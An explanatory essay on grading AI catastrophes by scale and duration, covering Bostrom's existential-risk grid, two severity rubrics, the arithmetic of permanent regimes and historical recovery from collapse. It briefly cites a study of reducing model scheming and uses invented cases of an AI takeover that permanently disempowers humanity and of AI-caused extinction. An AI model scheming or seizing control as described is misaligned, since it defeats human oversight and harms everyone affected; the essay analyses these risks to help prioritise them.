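# Judging AI catastrophes by scale and duration, and when a risk counts as existential

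## Harm, catastrophe and existential risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm on very different scales. A lending program may turn down a qualified applicant, a driverless car may crash, or a chatbot may leak someone's personal details. At the extreme, some researchers think that advanced AI could kill every human being or permanently take away people's control over their future. When *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) surveyed the subject, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, held more than 1,000 cases in which an AI system had caused harm or nearly done so. There is no such record for the most extreme disasters, so comparing them with smaller harms requires definitions that work for both.

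Grey and Segerie say it is useful to compare AI dangers because resources are limited and some dangers need attention sooner than others. The comparison usually considers scale, which is how many people a harm reaches and how badly it hurts them, and duration, which is how long the harm lasts. People in this field use "existential" roughly to mean events that destroy most of the value or potential of humanity's future. Do scale and duration together determine how bad an AI failure is, and whether it is existential?

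### Hazards, harms and risks

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, hazardous events and risks, which people conflate in ordinary speech. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety engineering methods to advanced AI, gives the usual definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and a risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

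Suppose that the software balancing a power grid has a fault that shows only under heavy load. The fault is the hazard, and it exists even when the grid is working normally. The hazardous event is the software disconnecting the wrong lines on a hot afternoon. The harm is the resulting deaths in hospitals and overheated flats, lost wages and spoiled medicine. Severity is the overall size of that harm, and probability is the chance that it happens. AI researchers more often speak of a "threat model", which is a stated causal path from an AI system or its use to a particular harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats this as nearly equivalent to the engineers' hazardous event.

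Definitions of "hazard" vary a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI and its dangers, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, so the word covers both the source and the event. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, separates hazards from incidents in *Name it to tame it*. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and the harms on the OECD's list include injury to people, violations of their rights and disruption of critical infrastructure.

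None of these definitions sets a minimum size, which matters because AI safety researchers often start from catastrophe and work backwards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a definition by Clymer and colleagues on which catastrophic harm means billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It then raises the question of whether goal misspecification, in which a developer gives a system an objective that only imperfectly matches what the developer wants, becomes a hazardous event only once the likely damage passes a billion dollars. It seems more sensible to treat the mismatch as a hazard from the start and to use the threshold to classify the harms that may result. Severity labels also mean little outside the scheme that defines them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the example of a language model whose biased output harms some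 groups more than others, and its "critical" rating begins at physical or mental injury to multiple people.

Probability and severity can also change separately. Protective equipment in a nuclear plant makes contact with a dangerous substance less harmful but doesn't remove the substance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research used extra training to cut the risk of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. The training made scheming less likely but didn't reduce the harm a scheming model could do.

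A risk is different from the event it is a risk of. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example of specialists blurring the two. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, modelling pandemics that start from a certain kind of research, gave each one a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues pointed out that this could mean either that one in ten thousand such pandemics would wipe out humanity, or that only one in ten thousand would carry any danger of doing so. The second reading is implausible, since any global pandemic carries at least some tiny danger of extinction. Calling the event an "existential catastrophe" would have avoided the ambiguity.

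A risk can exist even when the feared event is impossible. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet be sure. Probability in this sense depends on the available evidence, so learning more can change it even if the physical facts stay the same.

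### Four invented cases

Four invented cases give these terms something to work on. They are neither records nor forecasts.

- Case A is a regional power cut. AI software that runs an electricity grid fails, and the power stays off for three weeks. The cut affects 30 million people, 2,000 of them die, and the region loses $60 billion.
- Case B is a pandemic that somebody starts with the help of AI. It kills 400 million people, about 5% of humanity, and costs $50 trillion. The world recovers within twenty years.
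- Case C is an AI takeover in which nobody dies. People live comfortably, but they can never again change how they are ruled.
- Case D is extinction. AI brings about the death of every human being.

The cases describe outcomes but not how likely they are. Baum (2009), in his review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that people generally define risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, so a very large harm can be a substantial risk even when it is unlikely. Measured by expected deaths, a one in a million chance of Case B (400 deaths) is a larger risk than a one in ten chance of Case A (200 deaths). This measure doesn't work for Case C, where no one dies and the harm has to be measured in some other way.

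### Bostrom's grid

The best-known way to compare dangers this different is a grid that Bostrom drew in 2002 and later revised. In the original, he described the magnitude of a risk by its probability, its scope (how large a group is at risk) and its intensity (how badly each member would suffer), but he plotted only scope and intensity. Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity could be endurable or terminal, which gives six cells. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. He marked the global, terminal cell with an X and called the risks in it existential.

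That version covered time in its columns, "endurable" and "terminal", rather than in a separate row. A harm was endurable if its victims could recover from it or find ways of coping, and terminal if it killed them or irreversibly crippled their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. A lifetime prison sentence counted as terminal for the prisoner. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it counted as endurable for humanity because humanity could eventually recover.

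Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, added a column for imperceptible harms and a trans-generational row, for risks that reach everyone who could come to exist as well as everyone alive. The version that most people now cite is in Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2013. It splits the long-lasting risks between two rows and renames the last column "crushing". The examples are Bostrom's own:

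| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations) | One original Picasso destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | One species of beetle lost | Global dark age | Ageing |
| Global (all or much of the living population) | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
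| Local (a region or a distinct group) | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal (one person) | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Bostrom calls the columns "severity", by which he means only how badly the population at risk would suffer, not the overall size of the harm. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. An endurable harm does significant damage without completely ruining quality of life. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

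The table's rows now take into account how long a harm lasts. A harm that goes on for centuries affects people who are not yet born, so a longer harm counts as a wider one. In the table, a short-lived tyranny is in the global row. If the same tyranny were permanent, it would move up two rows to the top right-hand corner, even though the people living under it might be no worse off on any given day.

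Counting a longer-lasting harm as a broader one depends on a view about value. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that a life of a given quality and length is worth the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He presents this as a simplified version of one class of moral theories and allows that one could relax it. Someone who thinks we owe less to people who may never be born has less reason to rank a 500-year harm so far above a five-year one.

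The move is also not quite complete, because the definition of "crushing" still includes the word "permanent". Most likely, the column now covers permanence within a person's life and the row covers permanence across generations. That would explain why a ten-year Reich was endurable in the 2002 version, where the test was whether humanity as a whole would recover. A short-lived global tyranny is crushing in the later grid because many of the people who live through it would not recover, and humanity's recovery is now covered by the rows.

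Existential risk is one corner of the grid. Bostrom and Cirkovic use the looser term "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could seriously damage human well-being across the world, which covers the whole upper right-hand part of the grid, where scope is at least global and severity is at least endurable. This includes every existential risk, but most kinds of global catastrophic risk are not existential. Convergence Analysis complains that people use the terms interchangeably and say "existential" when they mean only extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review that adopts Bostrom's later definition, also counts as existential a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and some dystopias that people survive.

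The grid classifies risks but does not measure how serious they are. Bostrom holds that, for a fixed probability, risks grow more serious towards the upper right, so a genocide ranks above a recession. The grid does not rank a genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, which is wider in scope but less severe.

### Where the four cases fall

Case A is local and endurable. Grey and Segerie, who apply Bostrom's categories to AI, list regional power cuts among their local risks, and Case A, which affects 30 million people for three weeks, fits that description. About one in 15,000 of the people affected dies. The event is crushing for each of those 2,000 people, and Bostrom noted in 2002 that a disaster humanity can endure may be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. The category depends on whose fate is in question, which for Case A as a whole is the region's.

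Case B is global and, for humanity, endurable. Bostrom and Cirkovic put the Spanish flu of 1918 in the same cell. Grey and Segerie give that pandemic's death toll as 50 to 100 million, so Case B, with 400 million deaths, kills at least four times as many people. "Endurable" is a hard word to use for so many deaths, but Bostrom insists that it does not mean acceptable or not very serious. One could argue that Case B is crushing instead, by focusing on the dead rather than the 95% who survive. It would not be existential in either column, because a world that recovers within twenty years has not suffered for numerous generations, let alone all of them, so the case stays in the global row.

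Case D goes in the corner because its severity is crushing and its scope is pan-generational. Death is crushing by definition, and extinction prevents all later generations from existing. The placement would be the same whether the deaths took an afternoon or a century, because pan-generational scope includes everyone who would otherwise have lived.

Case C is hard to classify. Its row is clear, since "never again" covers every future generation, but its column depends on what people's lives are compared with. If severity means how life feels from day to day, comfortable people suffer an endurable harm at most, and Case C belongs beside the destruction of cultural heritage, one cell short of existential. Most of Bostrom's writing supports classifying it as existential. The lifetime prisoner in his 2002 paper counts as a terminal case however decent the prison. His 2008 definition compares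 quality of life with "what would otherwise have been possible", not with present comfort. His original list of existential risks includes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over, and a stable world government that realises only a small part of the good it could. Grey and Segerie also count the permanent disempowerment of humanity, in which people lose real influence over the course of society for good, as existential.

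On that reading, Case C joins Case D in the corner only if permanent rule deprives humanity of most of its potential. The description of the case leaves this open, because rulers whom nobody can remove might still rule well. Convergence Analysis would not call a loss existential if it fell short of the vast majority of humanity's potential.

Human rights practice can classify Case C as severe without first settling what people might have become. The UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a glossary entry for companies that follow the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, defines an impact as severe if it meets any one of three criteria: its gravity, the number of people it affects, or its irremediability, meaning how hard it would be to restore the victims to the enjoyment of their rights. Case C qualifies on irremediability alone, since nobody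 can give its people back the power to change their rulers. The threshold is low, however, because a single wrongful death also meets it.

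## Counting how many people are harmed, and how badly

Bostrom's grid sorts harms without measuring them, so it is little help in ranking two dozen AI risks. The usual tool for that is a severity rubric, a table that grades several kinds of harm in numbered levels. People who build one choose the units, such as deaths, dollars or damage to democratic institutions, and then decide where each level begins. Finally, they declare the levels equal across units, so that a level 4 loss of money counts the same as a level 4 loss of life.

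When a rubric places a number of deaths and an amount of some other harm at the same severity level, it sets an exchange rate between them. Rubrics rarely include this rate explicitly, but readers can calculate it from the thresholds. It varies a lot, both between rubrics and within them.

### Which harms get a column

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes system safety as a field that for decades aimed to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. Safety engineers needed only a few units to measure those harms. Governments and researchers now want AI safety to cover systemic harms as well, and most of those have no obvious unit.

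Many AI rubrics take their list of harms from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) defines an AI harm as one that somebody or something suffers, or could suffer, and that has a direct link to an AI system. CSET left the severity and spread of harm to future versions of the framework.

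In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Simon Mylius (2025) describes using a language model to rate the reports in the AI Incident Database on a severity scale that uses CSET's categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* publishes such ratings. It began with ten categories and now has thirteen, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. According to the repository, rating incidents one at a time misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

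A rubric can only be used to score the harms it has columns for. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI harms, uses a different public collection of incidents, AIAAIC, whose categories include autonomy and reputation. The CSET list has no separate column for either. Autonomy is most of what people lose in Case C, the takeover in which nobody dies, so anyone using a rubric without an autonomy column has to grade the case under another heading.

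### The Delphi rubric

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the work of CSET and Mylius for a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. For each AI risk within their expertise, these experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, looking five years ahead. The full rubric has ten columns, of which four are enough to show how it works:

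| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | None, or a brief local outage | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | A city without power | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Several towns lose services | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
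| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | Several countries without power | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The threshold for level 5 matters a lot because the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching it. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, just below level 5, belong to no level, and the property damage column has the same gap.

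Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap in financial losses and explain how it arose. Level 5 originally began at $10 billion. When they tried the rubric on six experts, they found that this was too low, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 where it was. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey more tiring for little gain in precision. That seems fair, but they could have closed the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion.

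Saeri and colleagues have a larger doubt about the last column, where Level 5 equates authoritarian lock-in (authoritarian rule so stable that it is unlikely ever to end) with more than 1 million deaths. They write that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million, which means two careful people could grade it a hundredfold apart. They think settling the question would take a separate Delphi study of the rubric.

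This matters more because MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level whenever several kinds of harm were possible. A disaster at level 4 in all ten columns therefore gets the same grade as one at level 4 in a single column. An event counts as catastrophic if it passes any one of the ten thresholds, so a $100 billion loss that kills nobody is level 5. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that different experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the same level.

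### Levels from Fibonacci numbers

The second rubric comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. The AI version has six levels of harm severity, and a formula sets the number of deaths at which each level ends.

The formula uses the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. From the eighth number onwards, the sequence runs 21, 34, 55, 89, 144, 233. Level 1 ends at 21 deaths, and the upper end of each later level is the previous level's upper end multiplied by the next Fibonacci number. Level 2 therefore ends at 21 × 34, or 714, and level 3 at 714 × 55, or 39,270. The upper end of level *n* is F(8) × F(9) × … × F(*n* + 7).

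The published table gives only the lower end of each level. These figures match the formula, since each is the product for the level below after rounding. The fourth and sixth columns here follow from the published figures:

| Level | Deaths from | Dollar damage from | Dollars per death | Out of work for a year or more | Formula's upper end (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 | 21 |
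| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 | 714 |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 | 39,270 |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million | 3,495,030 |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 | 503,284,320 |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 | Most people cannot earn a living | 117,265,246,560 |

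Two cells in the table look like misprints. Level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work, which is lower than the threshold for level 3, but the pattern of 300 people out of work per death would give about a billion. Level 4 starts at $40 billion, but the pattern of $10 million per death would give $400 billion. An example elsewhere in the paper puts a $500 billion loss at level 4, which fits either figure.

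A more serious problem is that the top level, level 6, gives the same grade to a disaster that 94% of people survive and one that nobody survives. Its upper end is 117 billion deaths, about fourteen times the number of people alive, so in practice it runs from half a billion deaths, about 6% of humanity, to the death of everyone. The Delphi rubric is coarser still, because it puts more than a million deaths and an existential threat to humanity in a single cell.

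Rubrics often have an open-ended top level because the number of levels is limited, but this makes them least precise about the worst harms. That loss of precision also carries over into later calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues combine severity with likelihood to give a risk level from 0 to 9, and severity levels 5 and 6 both give a 9 for anything with at least a one in ten chance of happening.

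### Steps that multiply

Both rubrics set each level's threshold at a multiple of the one below. Death tolls can range from one to more than eight billion, so equal steps of, say, a million deaths would put almost every disaster in history in the lowest few levels. Multiplying also suits the evidence, because someone forecasting an unprecedented accident may be able to judge whether it would kill thousands or millions, but not whether it would kill 3,000 or 4,000. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands partly to avoid that kind of false precision.

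Each level of the rubric spans a wider range than the one before, whereas every step on a true logarithmic scale multiplies by the same amount. Level 2 covers roughly a 34-fold range of deaths, level 3 a 55-fold range and level 5 a 144-fold range. The widening ranges are meant to reflect how AI harms can cascade through society and jump to a different order of magnitude. This keeps the rubric short, but it puts a disaster that kills 4 million people in the same level as one that kills 490 million.

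Plain tenfold steps would be finer, but they would require ten levels instead of six. They still wouldn't isolate extinction, because the top level would start at a billion deaths. No rubric that only counts deaths isolates extinction well. The death of 99% of humanity and the death of everyone differ by about 1% in the count, and they are almost the same point on a logarithmic scale. Separating them requires a level defined by something other than a number of deaths, such as "no survivors".

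Averaging the level numbers can also mislead, because each level stands for many times more harm than the one below it. Suppose that one AI risk is certain to kill 50 people, which is level 3 on the Delphi rubric. Another has an even chance of doing nothing (level 1) or killing 2 million people (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 3, but the expected deaths are 50 for the first and 1 million for the second. Saeri and colleagues report mean severities of this kind. Two of their risks, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, tie at 3.49, although the experts thought the former more likely to end in catastrophe. They also publish the full spread of answers, which includes the information lost in the mean.

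Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, try to avoid the problem by using only the order of the levels. They point out that a rating scale ranks harms from lower to higher but doesn't justify treating the distances between levels as equal. They count how many of 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker fall at each level, then measure how unevenly those counts are spread, using a version of the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. Environmental harm has the highest score, 0.461, and they suggest that high-scoring categories may deserve a closer look when people set priorities.

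This seems a poor guide to priorities. Under Giudici and colleagues' formula, the index would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, so environmental harm comes top because nearly all the incidents got the same low rating for it. It comes last of the ten categories on a separate measure of how far ratings lean towards the upper levels. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index value does not mean greater absolute severity. Respecting the order of the levels avoids one mistake, but it can't show how much worse one level is than another.

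### The price of a life

The Delphi rubric's exchange rate between deaths and money is lower at level 5 than at levels 3 and 4. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate a death with $1 million. Level 5 begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a death. Under the original threshold of $10 billion, it would have been $10,000. The rate falls because level 4 covers a 10,000-fold range of deaths but only a 1,000-fold range of money, so the drop need not mean that anyone on the team thinks a life is worth less in a large disaster.

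Wisakanto and colleagues started with deaths and converted them into the other units. At four of the six levels, they treat one death as equivalent to $10 million. US government agencies use similar values, which economists call the value of a statistical life, when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. Economists derive these values from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for a small change in their own risk of dying. The rubric also treats one death as equal to 300 people losing their jobs for a year or more, which values each lost job at about $33,000.

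A dollar value for a life that is based on small risks to individuals stops making sense when a large share of humanity dies. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths would come to $5,000 trillion, while the world's household wealth is only some hundreds of trillions. That is probably why level 6 starts at $400 trillion, although this lowers the value per life to $800,000.

The dollar value assigned to each death affects which losses look important in a disaster. In Case A, the regional power cut, 2,000 people die and the region loses $60 billion. At $10 million a death, the deaths are equivalent to $20 billion, a third of the economic loss. At $100,000 a death, they are equivalent to $200 million, and the economic loss is 300 times as large. An official using the lower value might sensibly spend the whole safety budget on keeping factories running and nothing on hospital generators.

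### Harms with no natural unit

Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but some other harms are harder to count. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression and the undermining of democratic institutions, and they don't claim to know. Their rubric gives short descriptions of such harms, which experts have to match to the case they are judging. The descriptions put harms in a plausible order within a column, but experts can't tell from them whether level 4 in one column is as bad as level 4 in another.

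One of the 24 risks in the study concerned the welfare of AI systems, on the supposition that some might be able to suffer. The ten columns cover harm to people, institutions or the environment, and none covers harm to AI systems or animals. For AI welfare, the instructions told the experts to use the human rights column and adjust it. Many found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

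One response is to do without a standard severity scale. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) decline to recommend one, though they count severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy and social norms as potentially intolerable. They recommend that organisations estimate impacts where they can, add qualitative assessments where they can't, and settle the thresholds by deliberation among many parties. This avoids false equivalences between different units of harm. But anyone who has to choose which of two risks to spend a budget on still implies an exchange rate between their harms.

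### Grading the four cases

If each case takes the highest level it reaches, as in the Delphi study, the grades are these:

| Case | Delphi rubric (1 to 5) | Fibonacci levels (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| A: regional power cut | 4 | 3 by deaths, 4 by dollars as printed |
| B: pandemic, 400 million deaths | 5 | 5 |
| C: takeover, no deaths | 5 | 6, by analogy with an example |
| D: extinction | 5 | 6 |

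Case A is level 4 on the Delphi rubric because 2,000 people die and several cities lose power. Its $60 billion loss has no grade because it falls in the gap. The same power cut might be level 5 if it were spread over several small countries, since the example for that level is several countries without power. On the Fibonacci levels, the deaths put Case A at level 3, and the loss puts it at level 4 only if that level really starts at $40 billion. If that figure is a misprint for $400 billion, Case A is level 3 on both counts.

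The Delphi rubric gives Cases B and D the same grade, although the world recovers from Case B within twenty years and nobody survives Case D. The Fibonacci levels barely separate them. With another 100 million deaths, Case B would join extinction in level 6. It would also reach level 6 if an assessor valued its 400 million deaths at $10 million each, because the total of $4,000 trillion is ten times that level's dollar threshold.

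Case C has no deaths and its description mentions no financial loss, so on those columns it would rank below a car crash. It gets a 5 on the Delphi rubric because of a single phrase about democratic collapse and lock-in. The Fibonacci table has no row for political freedom, so an assessor has to use its illustrative examples. One level 6 example is an AI system that robustly disempowers humanity, which is close to what happens in Case C. An assessor who thought the level 5 example of unprecedented social control and oppression fit better would grade the case one level lower.

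So Case C is supposed to match at least 1 million deaths on one rubric and at least 500 million on the other, while Saeri and colleagues suggest 100 million. None of these figures comes from a measurement. The Delphi grade also doesn't depend on Case C being permanent, which is what makes it so alarming. A worldwide takeover that fell apart after five years would still be a global democratic collapse, and therefore still level 5.

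## How long a harm lasts, and whether it can be undone

A grade that took time into account would be harder to design than it sounds, because "how long will this last?" can mean three things: how long the harm goes on (duration), how hard the harmful process is to stop once it has begun (persistence), or whether people will ever get back what they lost. A loss is irrecoverable if there is no realistic way back to a comparably good future.

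How long a harm lasts and whether it can be undone are often linked, but not always. The only copy of a manuscript can burn in a minute, and anyone nearby with a bucket of water could stop the fire, but once the manuscript has burned, the text is gone for good. By contrast, the volcanic eruption of 536 had long effects that eventually passed. According to Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, an essay on large historical crises, its dust dimmed the sun for almost two years and started a cold period that lasted until around 660. No one could have stopped it, but the climate eventually warmed again.

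As with Bostrom's categories, the answer also depends on whose loss is being judged. The Sassanian Empire in Iran, which suffered both the cold and the plague that followed, collapsed over the next century and never came back. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed around 140,000 people. A Happier World, a video channel that has summarised the philosopher William MacAskill's work on collapse, notes that some trains and water pumps were running again within days and that the population had returned to its earlier size within a decade. The deaths were permanent even though the city recovered. For the largest risks, the relevant loss is that of humanity as a whole.

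Harm that builds slowly can be as permanent as harm from a sudden event. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that several undramatic failures can interact and end as badly as a single sudden disaster. Their AI examples include automated cyberattacks and propaganda, which might weaken international cooperation until countries can no longer deal with other dangers.

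### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose that a bad state of affairs, such as a tyranny, has the same chance *p* of ending every year. It survives the first year with probability 1 − *p*, and each later year with the same probability again, so the chance that it survives *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. Some values:

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
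|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

Calling a regime permanent is a much stronger claim than calling it very stable. A regime with a 1% yearly chance of falling would seem very secure to the people living under it, but it has only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. For a regime to have even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling, *p*, must satisfy (1 − *p*)^1,000,000 = 1/2. That makes *p* about 7 in 10 million, so this regime is about 14,000 times less likely to fall in any given year than the first.

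All this assumes that the regime's yearly chance of falling stays constant, which seems unlikely. Rulers might become more secure as they get rid of rivals, or as they hand enforcement to AI systems that never age or defect. If the yearly chance of falling starts at 1% and halves every century, the regime has about a 13% chance of lasting forever, compared with none if it stays at 1%.

We may also not know what *p* is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a regime's *p* is 1% a year, and a 10% chance that it is zero, meaning the regime can't fall. The average *p* is 0.9%, and putting that into the formula gives about a 0.01% chance that the regime lasts 1,000 years. The correct answer is just over 10%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the regime can't fall. For very long durations, the best guess at *p* matters much less than the chance that *p* is close to zero.

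Finally, the formula counts any kind of ending, even one in which nobody recovers what they lost. A tyranny might collapse into a nuclear war, for example, or give way to a second tyranny.

### What past disasters show about recovery

No known collapse has killed more than about 20% of the world's population, according to A Happier World, so the historical evidence comes from disasters much smaller than the ones that worry people most.

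The Black Death is the usual example of a catastrophe from which civilisation recovered. Davies estimates that it killed about 40% of Europe's population in four years. A Happier World says it killed about a tenth of humanity, while a 2020 review of the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in the science magazine Undark says as much as a fifth. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little lasting damage to the continent's technology or economy. Ord thinks that even a severe pandemic would leave enough survivors to rebuild whatever civilisation had lost.

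Other societies took many centuries to recover, or never did. The city of Rome didn't pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years later. The Classic Maya civilisation broke down in the eighth and ninth centuries and never revived, although a simpler successor grew up in Yucatan. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Indigenous peoples survived, but Davies describes the crisis as terminal for societies across the continent. Historically, then, people have survived catastrophes much more often than particular civilisations have.

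The broadest data come from archaeology. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) describes a study by Riris and colleagues that combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies, covering 30,000 years. The study used the number of dated remains as a proxy for population, since more people leave more remains. Most population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered more declines tended to recover faster, which is another reason to doubt a constant yearly chance of recovery. Jehn infers that modern civilisation might recover slowly because it has been through few declines. That inference seems shaky, because survivors of an industrial society would have tools and books that prehistoric farmers lacked.

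### Whether a collapse would lead to extinction

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considered disasters far larger than any in the historical record. She judged that extinction within about a generation would be "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died but the infrastructure and climate were unharmed, "very unlikely" if something like a nuclear winter killed 90% of people and left 800 million, and "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% died and 800,000 survived. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

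Part of Rodriguez's reasoning is that survivors could live off leftover food and goods for between a year and a decade, and use that time to learn to farm, fish or hunt. People used to supermarkets might be bad at this. She gives the example of the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 well-equipped men died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the local Inuit. But she also estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom would already have the skills they need.

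She also argues numerically, applying the survival formula to groups of people instead of years. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%, although it is hard to believe that a group of a million would have a 99% chance of dying out.

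The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that it underestimates the danger if they are not. A drought may wipe out one group and spare the others, but if there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are.

### Obstacles to rebuilding

Survivors of a collapse might stagnate indefinitely, a possibility Rodriguez set aside. Jehn roughly estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern industrial society would take about 5,000 years under favourable conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Most of that time would be spent developing agriculture and then complex states, and only about 500 years industrialising. Many collapses would leave survivors well ahead of hunting and gathering. According to A Happier World, which follows MacAskill, humanity would probably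 recover even if 99% of people died, though it could take centuries.

The best-known objection is that we have used up the easy resources. The Industrial Revolution ran on coal near the surface, and much of that is gone. A Happier World accepts that 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialise without accessible coal, and gives this as an extra reason to shut coal plants. Ores are less of a problem because, as Jehn points out, people have already refined a great deal of metal that survivors could melt down. Coal can't be reused once it is burnt, and although charcoal could replace some of it, making the charcoal would take a lot of forest.

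Survivors might also lose the knowledge they need to rebuild. A Happier World replies that 80 million people would probably include some engineers and chemists, and would still have humanity's written knowledge. Having seen a technology can also help people recreate it. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built much earlier if someone had thought of it. These advantages are largest in the first few decades, while trained people are still alive and most books are still readable.

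A less familiar problem is that the population might not grow back. In the Malthusian model, a disaster that kills people but spares farmland leaves each survivor with more land, so incomes rise and families grow. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) compares this model with two other standard models of fertility. According to Alexandrie's summary, only the Malthusian model clearly predicts regrowth after a disaster that kills people without destroying much else. If the disaster destroys people, machines and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three predicts regrowth, because each survivor has the same resources as before and no new reason to have more children. These results fall far short of showing that regrowth is unlikely, but a failure to regrow would matter a lot. A disaster that kills 10% of people and leaves every later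 generation 10% smaller prevents as many future lives per death as extinction does.

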